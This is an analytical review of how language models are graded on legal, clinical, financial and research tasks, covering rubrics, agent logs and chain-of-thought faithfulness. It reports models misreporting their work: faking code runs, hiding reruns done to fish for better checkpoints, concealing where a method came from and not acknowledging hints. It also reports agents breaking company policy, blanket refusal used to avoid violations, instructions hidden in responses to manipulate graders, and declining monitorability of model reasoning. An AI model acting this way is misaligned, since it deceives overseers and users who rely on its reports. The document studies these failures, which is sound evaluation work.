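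A model answer gives one line of reasoning to one result, so a judge that grades against it may mark down a sound answer that differs. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading open-text legal answers, reports that this happened in a German benchmark. The benchmark's judge disagreed with human graders most over presentation and over answers that reached their result by different reasoning. The review also notes that the three experts who helped validate LEXam's judge agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. Matching a single expert is therefore not a very demanding standard for a judge.

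*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) used seven law faculty experts, one per subject, instead of model judges to mark 189 essays by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus. The average score was 25.6 out of 100, and a candidate who scores below 25 automatically fails the real exam. No essay reached the top band, and 86% were in the lowest. The models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and because each subject had only one marker, it is impossible to tell how much strict marking affected the results.

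The experts' comments are more informative than the average. Seeing sample essays first improved the models' formatting more than their legal analysis. The share of comments about poor format fell from 28% to 6%, while the share about weak application of the law to the facts fell only from 36% to 31%.

A law graduate then checked every statute and precedent that the models mentioned and found that 67% of the references to precedents were false, compared with 15% of those to statutes. Without sample essays, o3 made 236 false references in 21 essays, while GPT-4o made 12 in total. Yet the experts gave o3 an average mark of 29.8 and GPT-4o 16.2. o3 cited far more law overall, and its essays may well have been better in other ways, but an overall mark is evidently a poor guide to whether the citations are real.

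### Answers the rubric did not foresee

Nagl's review takes its standards partly from German law, which forbids examiners to mark a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong or to penalize the same error twice.

LEGIT breaks the second rule. In the insurance example, one response wrongly gave choking as the cause of death. It then lost points for concluding that the cause was external, that the death was an insured accident, and that the insurer should pay. In total, it lost 6.5 of the 10 points because of that one mistake. Nagl recommends judging later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision, so that only new errors lose further marks. The examiner decides how many marks to deduct for the original error.

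Defensible alternative answers are harder to score. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for discussing whether a contract is valid and 6 for discussing whether the seller breached it. A candidate who argues convincingly that the contract is invalid has no reason to discuss a breach, and so can get at most 4 of the 10 points. Rescaling the total to 4 would let the candidate get full marks for much less work. Nagl proposes writing a separate path for each foreseeable alternative, with comparable opportunities to earn points, and sending answers that take an unforeseen path to a human examiner.

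Expert rubrics work best when they give credit for arguments instead of results. A criterion such as "says that the contract is valid" rewards guessing and penalizes a good argument that it is invalid. The criterion "states the requirements for a valid contract and applies them to the facts" avoids both problems.

These proposals are sensible but mostly untested. Nagl found no study that had checked how automatic graders treat defensible alternatives or follow-on errors, although these are the points on which law differs most from a subject with an answer key. A simple test would be to have lawyers write equally good essays for both sides of a question and check whether the grader gives them similar marks.

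Nagl thinks a model may draft the rubric, but the examiner must review and adopt it before grading starts. Rubrics that models write alone have so far been worse than those written by experts. However, expert rubrics take a long time to prepare, and each PLawBench question took about three hours.

Expert rubrics often seem worth the expense. In one study that Nagl reviews, GPT-5 marked German law exams with and without the examiners' sample solution and marking scheme. Having both raised its agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. But the benefit isn't guaranteed, since the same materials lowered the agreement of GPT-5.1, a newer model, and the study covered only 87 scripts.

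### A fixed scale for clinical reasoning

Most clinical rubrics are specific to one study, so their scores are hard to compare. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) proposes REACT-AI, a scale that would stay the same across cases and models. It divides clinical reasoning into 13 parts and describes the observable behaviour required for each score on each part, so raters match the response to a description instead of forming a general impression.

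The publication is a protocol for a planned study, and the researchers expect results in winter 2027. In the first phase, six leading models will respond to five urgent-care cases, with and without extended reasoning. Medical students have already answered the same cases, and five expert clinicians will too. Human raters and model judges will both score the models' responses, and no judge will score a model from its own family. In the second phase, the model judges alone will score 3,600 responses to 100 more cases.

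The second phase depends on how well the judges agree with the human raters in the first. The protocol requires a weighted kappa of at least 0.60 and an intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, above 0.75. Agha and colleagues chose these measures over ordinary correlation because a judge that gave every response exactly two points too many would still correlate perfectly with the experts.

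The threshold may be hard to meet. Seven clinician-educators used the original version of the scale to rate people in simulated scenarios, and their weighted kappa was only 0.56. If clinicians disagree that much on REACT-AI, a judge that scores reliably could still miss the threshold because the human scores are unreliable.

Agha and colleagues also summarise results from other clinical rubrics. In a study of 21 models, final diagnoses were mostly accurate, but the models did worse at listing alternative diagnoses and handling uncertainty. In another evaluation, of 1,453 cases, models often skipped critical steps. Both results fit the idea that a correct diagnosis can hide incomplete work. But a model may leave out alternatives because it is confident or because nobody asked for them, and scoring the text alone can't distinguish these cases from a failure to consider alternatives.

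In a randomised trial on complex heart cases, three specialists used a ten-part rubric to compare assessments without knowing who had written them. They preferred those by cardiologists using AMIE, a medical AI system, 46.7% of the time, and those by cardiologists alone 32.7% of the time. The trial measured the quality of doctors' work with an AI system, which matters more to a hospital than the system's score by itself, but it provides less evidence of how the system reasons.

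### Fatal errors and stock phrases

The most worrying result for rubrics is one Nagl reports from the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. A model judge given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The human committee scored them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

Adding up points makes it likely that some responses with serious errors will score highly. PRBench defines a critically detrimental error as one that makes a response fundamentally invalid, harmful or unethical, and gives it a weight of −8 to −10. If a rubric's positive weights total 100, a response that meets every positive criterion but makes one such error still scores at least 0.90. An error that the rubric's author didn't anticipate doesn't lower the score unless it causes the response to fail a positive criterion.

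One remedy is to let certain errors override the total score. In PLawBench's consultation questions, a response that gives severely harmful or illegal guidance loses all its points. Nagl similarly recommends that examiners decide in advance which errors are enough by themselves to fail a script. Nobody has tested whether such a rule would have caught the errors in the Polish judgments, and the judge would still have to recognise them.

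Rubrics may also be poor at ranking whole responses. In JudgmentBench, a study Nagl describes, practising attorneys assessed responses that researchers had deliberately produced at three levels of quality. The attorneys' rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended levels when they compared responses in pairs, but only 0.15 when they used rubrics. The test is somewhat unfair to rubrics, because the researchers' prompts changed every aspect of quality at once, and real responses are often better in one respect and worse in another. Rankings also don't show what to fix, but a firm that only wants to know which of two models drafts better memos might do well to have its lawyers compare the memos directly.

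Some criteria are easy to satisfy without analysing the case. A model could add "state taxes may also apply" to every tax memo and earn the 4 points each time. The risk grows when developers use rubric scores as a training reward. Lee and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its LEGIT score, and it got more orders and issues right but covered fewer issues, presumably because it learned to avoid the doubtful ones. Instructions hidden in a response can also manipulate the grader. In tests that Nagl cites, 57% of these attacks on rubric-based graders succeeded.

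Even a legitimately earned high score mainly reflects the quality of the written product. PRBench's total includes points for following instructions and for practical usefulness. Clients will value both, but they have little to do with whether the legal analysis is sound. An evaluator interested in reasoning should look separately at the criteria for accuracy and at those for applying the law to the facts, a step the experts in Japan found weak in many essays.

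## Grading the work of agents on long professional tasks

An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as searching, running code or writing a file, and uses the result to decide what to do next. The methods described so far grade what a model writes, but an agent also leaves a log of its actions, which an evaluator can check against outside evidence. If a response gives IBM's total assets and cites the annual report, the log shows whether the agent opened the report and what figure it found.

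### Scoring each stage of a financial calculation

*FinDeepIndicator* has 3,350 questions on 234 financial indicators and scores formula, data and calculation separately. One question asks for IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets from 2019 to 2021. An agent has to identify the formula, find two figures for each of the three years, calculate three ratios and pick the smallest.

A language model first sorts each response into a formula, a table of raw data, a table of calculated indicators and a final answer. A model judge scores the formula from 0 to 2, accepting equivalent versions. A program then compares each table with a reference table, allowing for rounding:

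table accuracy = matching cells ÷ cells in the reference table

Suppose an agent uses the right formula but copies IBM's total assets for 2020 from the wrong line, so that five of its six figures and two of its three ratios are correct. If 2021 still has the lowest ratio, the final answer is correct anyway. Under final-answer accuracy, the work would get full credit even though it contains a figure that would mislead anyone who reused it.

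The researchers tested seven models with a single web search, then ran the best three (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Max and Gemini 3 Flash) as agents that could search repeatedly and run Python. The best system got only about 40% of final answers right, although most systems got more than 70% of formulas right. Stronger models have come out since, so the 40% figure may be out of date. To find out where the agents went wrong, the researchers identified the first error in each of 300 failed responses.

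| First error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong figure retrieved | 50.1% |
| Required figure missing | 19.8% |
| Wrong period | 10.2% |
| Wrong unit conversion | 7.6% |
| Wrong formula | 8.6% |
| Wrong calculation | 2.7% |
| Wrong quantity given as the answer | 1.0% |

The first four rows are all data errors and make up 87.7% of the failures. This suggests that access to a good database would help the models more than training in finance. A firm that saw only the 40% might instead conclude that the models don't understand finance.

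An experiment mostly confirmed this. When the researchers supplied the formula and the data, accuracy generally rose above 80% for indicators based on company accounts or national statistics, and often came close to 100%. But it stayed much lower on the harder questions about technical indicators, such as moving averages, which require long calculations on past prices.

The table therefore probably understates calculation errors. An agent that retrieves the wrong prices and then averages them incorrectly is counted only under data, because the data error came first. The score for the calculation stage overstates calculation errors, because an agent that divides correctly but uses a wrong figure gets a wrong ratio and loses credit for calculation as well as for data. Supplying the correct data, as the researchers did, is a better way to separate calculation errors from data errors.

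These scores also come from the response, not the log, so an agent that recalled IBM's total assets from its training would get the same credit as one that looked them up.

### Checking the log against a procedure

*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators of agents in critical work should check both an agent's answer and how the agent reached it. If they check only the answer, nobody can trace a failure to its source, users may trust a plausible answer that has no basis, and unverified facts can pass into later work. In the paper's tests, agents read an answer from a caption instead of analysing the image, relied on a paper's abstract instead of the full text, and pretended to run code.

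In this method, a person writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each task. A model judge reads the whole log, which can run to hundreds of thousands of words, and answers each question. The compliance score is the share of "yes" answers, and a weighted version deducts more for riskier omissions.

In one task, the agent has to find the total points scored by drivers older than 28 in the Formula 1 race after the one in which Kimi Räikkönen said "leave me alone, I know what I'm doing". The correct answer is 46. The 12 checks include whether the agent looked up the 2012 calendar, named the right race, listed the right five drivers and added their points with code.

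GPT-4.1 answered correctly and had a weighted compliance score of 84. It failed only the last check, because it added the points without running code. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 and followed the procedure closely, but it chose the wrong drivers, so its answer was wrong. o3-mini scored 25. It never checked the calendar, picked a race from 2013 and pretended to run the code.

Gritta and colleagues wrote checklists for five new tasks and for 15 from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants.

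| Model | Correct, new tasks | Correct, GAIA | Weighted compliance, new tasks | Weighted compliance, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4 of 5 | 8 of 15 | 79.8 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3 of 5 | 5 of 15 | 79.6 | 70.2 |
| o3-mini | 2 of 5 | 6 of 15 | 39.7 | 44.3 |

On GAIA, o3-mini got one more answer right than GPT-4.1-mini, although it skipped far more of the required steps. A firm that needs to know where its figures came from would care about the skipped steps. But 20 tasks are too few to show whether following the steps predicts accuracy, and none of them required the specialist knowledge used in the critical professions that motivate the argument.

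The method seems workable. GPT-4.1, the best of three judges, agreed with people on more than 95% of the checks. That is much higher agreement than most judges reach when assessing reasoning, probably because whether an agent ran code is a matter of fact.

### Completing a task by breaking the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, counted how often agents reached the right result improperly. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline bookings and shop orders for simulated customers under a written company policy. For each completed task, GPT-5 acted as a judge and compared what the agent read, did and said:

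- Did its actions comply with the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Had it done what it told the customer it had done?
- Did the details it gave match those it had retrieved?

Two further checks tested whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. Cao and colleagues call a completed task that fails any check a corrupt success. Across GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, 27% to 78% of the reported successes were corrupt. The models completed 18% to 58% of tasks in all four attempts, but only 2% to 24% when corrupt successes didn't count.

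Errors by the judge could explain some of this. If each of the six checks independently failed 5% of clean conversations by mistake, about 26% of clean conversations would fail at least one (1 − 0.95⁶). That is close to the lowest reported figure but far below the highest. The failures also vary in seriousness, since leaving a question unanswered is poor service but skipping an authorisation could cost the company money.

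Agents had a similar problem on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of workplace web tasks. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports that they completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy. More than a third of the completed tasks therefore involved a violation.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) found far fewer violations. In 2,640 attempts at tasks with at least one explicit prohibition, agents broke a prohibition in 232. In another 644, they obeyed the prohibitions but left out something the task required. The other 1,764 attempts succeeded. Even if all 232 violations occurred in otherwise complete attempts, only about 12% of such attempts would have broken a rule (232 ÷ 1,996).

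The studies use different rules as well as different models and tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* checks for specific forbidden actions and changes to protected records, while Cao and colleagues also count false statements to customers. A benchmark's built-in checks may cover only some of the rules that apply. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) had to relabel the logs from a newer version of τ-bench because the benchmark's own checks didn't establish compliance with every relevant policy.

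### Two tests of AI research

Research is harder to grade because an open question has no answer key or agreed procedure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the character of the data a tabular model receives. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a further budget for experiments.

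The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and request a clearer rewrite. Yet the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One grader called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no such signal could work after the few it tried had failed.

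A benchmark that scored only the engineering would have rated these agents highly, but the conclusions in their papers were weak, partly for reasons visible in the logs. The agent studying personas had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected all six of its initial approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one in the remaining 110 hours. Both had an AI reviewer that rejected every draft, and they responded mainly by adding caveats.

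It is harder to say which features of a log indicate bad research. An evaluator who scored budget use, for example, would have learned little about the quality of the work. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, but when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, and its paper had many of the same weaknesses.

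The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But some of the graders' main objections, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, have little to do with which approach they preferred. The agents' own AI reviewers raised many of them too. The study also covered only two questions, which is a very small sample.

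In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol had both repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If a method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. During the work, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own, so both write-ups made the work look better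 than it was.

This is perhaps the clearest case for keeping a log. Someone who read only Sol's write-up could not have known about the reruns, however carefully they checked its reasoning. The evidence also doesn't depend on whether a model's stated reasons are true, because the log records the reruns either way.

A log can also show where an idea came from. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human paper, got the highest score with a partial version of the human method. It never mentioned that method when it presented its own, but its log showed that it had searched the project's code for the method's abbreviation.

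Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. The two studies differed in both models and goals. Rerunning an experiment can raise a score but does little for a paper that reports a negative result.

Reading logs and papers this closely takes experts days, so it won't scale to thousands of projects without automation. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports rapid progress in checking papers that evaluate public policies. On test papers with a single error each, the share of errors found by the best AI verifiers rose from about 30% to 99% in the eighteen months to July 2026. But a verifier can find an undisclosed rerun only if it also has the record of what the agent ran.

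### Required steps and unusual routes

Scoring an agent's procedure can penalise good work done in an unexpected way. In the Formula 1 task, GPT-4.1 lost 16 points out of 100 for adding five small numbers without running code. GPT-4.1-mini lost only 3 for choosing the wrong drivers, which made its answer wrong. Few managers would prefer GPT-4.1-mini's work, but Gritta and colleagues deliberately gave more weight to tool use, and they leave the choice of weights to experts in each field.

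The benchmark can also be at fault. Cao and colleagues examined 131 corrupt successes by hand and found that some task definitions had left out legitimate ways of doing the task. Gritta and colleagues recommend that people look at any case where compliance and accuracy diverge, since the agent may have taken a shortcut or found a valid method that nobody had foreseen.

The best reply to this objection is that some steps are part of the job even when the result is right. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) includes tasks with mailboxes under a litigation hold, which is an order to keep documents that a lawsuit may require. The hold appears in the company's records but not in the agent's instructions. An agent that deletes such a mailbox may destroy evidence, even if it does everything else well. Likewise, a correct diagnosis doesn't excuse treating a patient without consent, and an auditor with the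 right figure still has to document its basis.

It therefore helps to ask whether breaking a rule does any harm when the answer is correct. Deleting evidence is still harmful, but adding five numbers without code is not, because the rule against it exists only to prevent mistakes. Before deducting marks for breaking that rule, an evaluator should show that agents that break it make more mistakes. Failing to check sources is less clear-cut. A figure recalled from memory may be correct, but a colleague can't verify it without repeating the search, so the omission matters if anyone has to review the work.

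A benchmark can enforce the necessary rules without prescribing the steps an agent takes. *CRM-Agent-Bench* does this by specifying what the agent must achieve and what it must not do. An agent could then avoid violations by refusing anything doubtful. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) guards against this by pairing some of its 41 tasks with a "safe twin". One task involves a 20% credit for a customer. Its twin looks the same, but staff have approved the credit and a linked record confirms it. Refusing the twin also counts as a violation, so an agent must check whether the approval exists to do well on both.

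## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A log can show that an agent opened a company's annual report, but not why it picked one figure over another. Usually the only explanation is the model's written reasoning, which may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect what determined the answer. This limits any method that grades the steps. A model can write a good explanation for an answer it reached some other way. Some models did this when they described features that a medical image did not contain. A model can also write a false step that has no effect on its answer, so finding the error doesn't necessarily explain the result.

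Reasoning models produce a long stretch of working, here called the thinking text, and then a response, which may include a shorter explanation. Either text can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not accurately show how the model reached its answer.

### Planting a hint

One way to test faithfulness is to ask a question twice, adding a hint the second time that points to a wrong option. In the chlamydia question, the hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is lupus. If the model switches to lupus, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint.

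Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues in a prompt could sway models' answers without appearing in their explanations. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method of testing explanations with such cues to that study. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tried six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

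Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched its answer to the wrong option named in a written hint. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was largely unrelated to model size. The table compares Claude's classifications with those of a second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models.

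| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key lists this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

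The keyword search and Claude disagreed most over the hint that gave a professor's opinion. The keyword search counted any mention of the opinion, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. Evidently the models often mentioned the professor and then argued for the option as if on its merits. A reader would at least know that the hint was there. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports an overall rate of 82.6% with the second method and 74.4% with a keyword search alone. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

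Chance may also explain some of the switches to the hinted answer that went unacknowledged. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, and a model's answer can change between runs by chance. A sixth hint, which added no text and only moved the target option to first place, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Answers switched to the target in 186 of those 5,976 runs, or about 3%. If the same share of the 29,880 runs with a written hint switched by chance, those roughly 930 switches could account for up to 30% of the 3,115 cases in which Claude found no acknowledgement.

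Hints that lead to right answers matter more for benchmark scores, because grading against the answer key won't detect them. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The figure for helpful hints may overstate the problem, because there is less reason to mention a hint when the model could have solved the puzzle without it.

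### Changing or removing the steps

An evaluator can also alter the reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, paraphrased it and added mistakes to it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

Suppose an evaluator changes the first result in the Garmin solution from 470.4 to 740.4 and has the model continue from there. A model that relies on that line should answer 740.4 − 870.1 = −129.7. If it still answers −399.7, it may not have used the line, or it may have corrected the error without saying so. The test therefore gives clearer evidence when the answer changes than when it stays the same.

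A cruder version of the test is to turn extended reasoning off. GPT-5.4 mini was much more accurate on the EngTrace engineering questions with extended reasoning than without it. The thinking text as a whole, or the process of writing it, must therefore contribute to the answers, but this comparison doesn't show which lines matter.

For calculations, a developer can guarantee part of the link between the written reasoning and the answer by having the model write a program and a computer run it, so that the answer has to come from the program. Young describes one such method, Faithful CoT, and notes that it doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that can't be translated into symbols. Even for the Garmin question, a program would show that the model divided by $20.01 but not why it used that figure.

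### Tracing what the conclusion uses

Long thinking texts contain false starts, corrections and checks, so it can be hard to tell which steps support the answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) map this structure. They split a text into steps, label each by its role, such as plan, inference or doubt, and link it to the earlier steps it builds on, corrects or comments on. Pairs of human annotators agreed closely on 31 texts. The researchers then used Google's Gemini models to annotate 1,260 more and judge whether each inference was correct.

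Three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-oss-120B) answered competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Of the erroneous steps in their reasoning, 79.6% had no link to a final answer, 6.0% supported a correct answer and 14.4% supported a wrong one. These figures give equal weight to each combination of model and test. If every error counts equally, the shares are 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%.

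The first result seems fairly reliable. The researchers checked 30 of the unused errors by hand and found that the annotation had missed a link in 10% of them. Removing a tenth of the unused errors would still leave about three quarters of all errors unused. In most of the 30, the model had abandoned the approach or corrected the step. About a fifth of the flagged errors in a separate sample were not errors, which adds some uncertainty.

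The evidence is much less clear about what happens to the remaining errors. The researchers also had GPT-5.1 annotate DeepSeek-R1's mathematics solutions, and the two sets of annotations agree only on the unused errors.

| Role of the erroneous step | Gemini annotations | GPT-5.1 annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Not used for a final answer | 89.3% | 89.7% |
| Used for a correct answer | 3.7% | 9.2% |
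| Used for a wrong answer | 7.0% | 1.1% |

Of the errors that contributed to an answer, about a third contributed to a correct one according to Gemini's annotations, compared with about nine in ten according to GPT-5.1's. The study therefore can't establish how often a correct answer depends on a false step. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 missed more links, which may explain part of the difference. They used the second annotator only on this set of solutions.

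The answer format also affects how often a model makes an error and still answers correctly. Qwen2.5-32B, an older model without extended reasoning, reached the correct answer after 23.3% of its errors on the multiple-choice science questions, but after only 3.6% of its errors on the mathematics questions. With four options to choose from, a model can get a molecule's structure wrong and still pick the right letter.

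A grader who fails a solution for any false step would penalise a reasoning model for trying an approach and dropping it. It makes more sense to trace the argument back from the conclusion and grade only the steps the conclusion depends on.

The links between steps describe the argument in the text, not what happened inside the model. To check whether the two match, the researchers blocked two models' access to one earlier step at a time and measured how much this changed their predictions of the words in later steps. These effects predicted the links in the text no better than assuming that each step depends on the few just before it. The measurement is noisy, since the distance between steps explained most of the effect. Still, an error may have influenced the answer even if the written argument doesn't use it, and some steps the argument relies on may have had little influence.

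### Answers the visible steps can't produce

Sometimes the visible steps couldn't have produced the answer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked models to count identical items, such as a's separated by commas. Each model counted reliably up to a certain length, typically about 50 items, and then quickly began to fail.

Dai and Fan used a language model to help classify the reasoning behind 697 wrong answers. In 434 of them (62%), the number returned could not be derived from the visible reasoning. One model answered 36 when there were 37 items and described making several checks, but showed no counting. Of 80 correct answers at lengths beyond a model's usual limit, 30 also came with no actual count. In one of these, the model gave up its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct.

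Only some of the 434 cases are evidence that a model got its number elsewhere. Others include reasoning that broke off before reaching a result, and in 140 of the 697 attempts the model kept recounting until it ran out of tokens. The clearest cases are the 57 in which the model named a number before counting and then confirmed it, and the 47 in which it described a method without carrying it out. Some providers release only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out counting the model did.

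Across 77 models tested with and without reasoning, the median change in how far they could count was zero, although reasoning used about 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that this is because the items are identical, so a model can write "36" as its running total but can't indicate which "a" was the 36th.

Most professional calculations don't have this difficulty, since each line of a ledger has its own date and description. When Dai and Fan gave models tasks with distinct items, the models did far better. One model that could count only 89 identical items followed a chain of almost 300 words, each pointing to the next. The 62% figure is therefore little guide to how often the working in a tax calculation misrepresents how the model reached its answer. The study does show that a model can write a convincing account of checks it never made.

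### When the reasoning is hidden

Graders often can't see the thinking text because some services hide it or provide only a summary. Five of the configurations that Dai and Fan tested exposed no reasoning text. In such cases, a grader has only the response, which may leave out much of the reasoning.

Young searched the thinking text and the response for words that referred to the hint. They appeared in the thinking text in about 87.5% of cases and in the response in about 28.6%. For GPT-oss-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the information, but the instructions asked them to select exactly one answer, so many may have just kept the response short. Whatever the cause, someone who read only GPT-oss-120B's responses would not have learned that a hint had changed its answers.

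The thinking text may also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, based on its pre-release tests of models, several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this was unintentional. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their initial training makes them better at predicting text.

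A more capable model could therefore score worse on a test that counts visible steps, because it no longer needs to write them down. An evaluator can ask for full working, and a professional often should. But if the model can solve the problem without the working, the working it writes may explain the answer to the reader without recording how the model found it.

### Judging the justification offered

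Written reasoning arguably doesn't need to show how a model reached its answer, because professional grading has always assessed the justification a person offers. A bar examiner can't see how a candidate reached a conclusion. A candidate who had a hunch and found the arguments afterwards still deserves full marks if the arguments are good. REACT-AI, the planned clinical scale, likewise scores only the reasoning that a model states.

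This reply is convincing when someone deciding whether to rely on a piece of work can check it. On the Garmin question, an accountant can trace each of the four figures to the company's report and redo the arithmetic. If the figures and arithmetic are correct, it doesn't matter whether the model remembered −399.7 from its training. The same is true of a legal memo whose reader can look up the authorities and follow the argument.

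The reply also applies to some predictions about future work. A model that writes sound justifications for hundreds of varied, unfamiliar problems will probably do so for the next similar one, whatever its internal process. The prediction is much weaker if the test problems are few or alike, because one hidden shortcut might work on all of them.

It doesn't cover cases where several answers are defensible and the question is why the model chose one. Suppose a company owns an asset that will earn $1 million a year indefinitely and carries it on its books at $12 million. Dividing the yearly income by a discount rate of 8% gives a value of $12.5 million, so the company doesn't have to record a loss. A rate of 10% gives $10 million, so it has to record a $2 million loss. If both rates are defensible, a model can write a sound memo for either.

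Now suppose the client has mentioned that it hopes to avoid a loss, and the model chooses 8% for that reason. This would be a serious fault, because an auditor has to be independent of the client, but no line of the memo would be wrong. As the hint tests suggest, an evaluator could detect the fault by running the same task with and without the client's remark and seeing whether the rate changes.

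The reply also doesn't help a developer who wants to find out why a model fails. If an answer came from a misremembered case but the explanation attributes it to a formula, the developer may correct the wrong thing. And when an explanation includes a claim that the model checked a source, a reader needs a log to confirm it, even if the rest of the explanation is sensible.

Perfect faithfulness isn't necessary for these purposes, though. Young describes a weaker requirement, that the written reasoning be informative about the behaviour that matters, even if it doesn't mirror the model's internal computation. Models' comments on their own work seem to meet this requirement to some extent. In the ReasoningFlow study, 78.1% of the steps that a reasoning model approved of in its comments were correct, compared with 66.2% of those it was unsure about and 45.6% of those it rejected.

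### Training on the visible steps

Training can make such signals less reliable. If a developer rewards a model for steps that a grader approves of, the model can get more reward by reasoning better or by writing steps that look better. The grader sees only the text, so it may approve of both equally.

A reader could tell that the model had recalled the shape of the hanging rope because its written reasoning mentioned having seen the problem before. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 correct answers come from memory, and its written reasoning mentions this for 15 of them. A grader that relies on such statements finds 15 unsupported answers. If training penalises the statements and they appear for only three answers, the grader finds three, and the reasoning score improves even though 30 answers still come from memory.

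The evidence for this concern is indirect, since none of it directly shows what happens when a developer rewards steps for looking professional. Young reports that when Chen, Benton and colleagues trained models with rewards for their answers, the models came to exploit hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models can both make models better at controlling what their thinking text contains. This finding does not show how often models use that ability to conceal anything. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that the usefulness of readable reasoning may be fragile, and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

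Rewarding sound derivations raised models' average scores in the PRIME experiments. A developer can keep some of the written reasoning's value as evidence of how the answer was reached by leaving the thinking text out of the reward and by evaluating the trained model with a grader that played no part in its training. Checks against something outside the text should also stay more reliable than judgments of style. For example, a grader can compare the figure a model gives for IBM's total assets with the annual report, even if the model has learned to sound careful.

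## Which measures predict competence in real work

A score is evidence of competence if it predicts how well a model will do the job. Researchers can test this by comparing the score with experts' judgments of the same responses, checking whether models that score higher also do better on new cases, or recording outcomes once the models are in use, such as deaths, complaints or errors found in later audits.

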